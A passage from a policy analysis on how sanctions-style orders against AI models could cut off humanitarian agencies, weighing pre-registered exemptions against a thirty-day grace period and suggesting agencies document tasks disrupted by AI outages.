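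Providers would also have to recognise exempt customers immediately. That should be easier than sorting users by nationality if agencies register their accounts beforehand. Providers would still be unable to identify an agency that gets its model through a software vendor, so it would probably lose access with everyone else.

A delay might be easier to obtain than an exemption. The United States has already allowed thirty days' grace in its sanctions on the Houthis and on two International Criminal Court officials. If orders against AI models gave aid organisations the same thirty days, an agency could move its complaint translation without interrupting it. It could not move a payroll system that takes 90 days to move, but it would have time to prepare a manual payroll.

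Aid agencies took more than twenty years after the first counter-terrorism resolutions to win a broad exemption for aid money, and they relied heavily on surveys and interviews about the work those rules had stopped. They have no such record for AI. An agency could start one by recording, at every AI outage or suspension, which tasks stopped, for how long, and who went without help.
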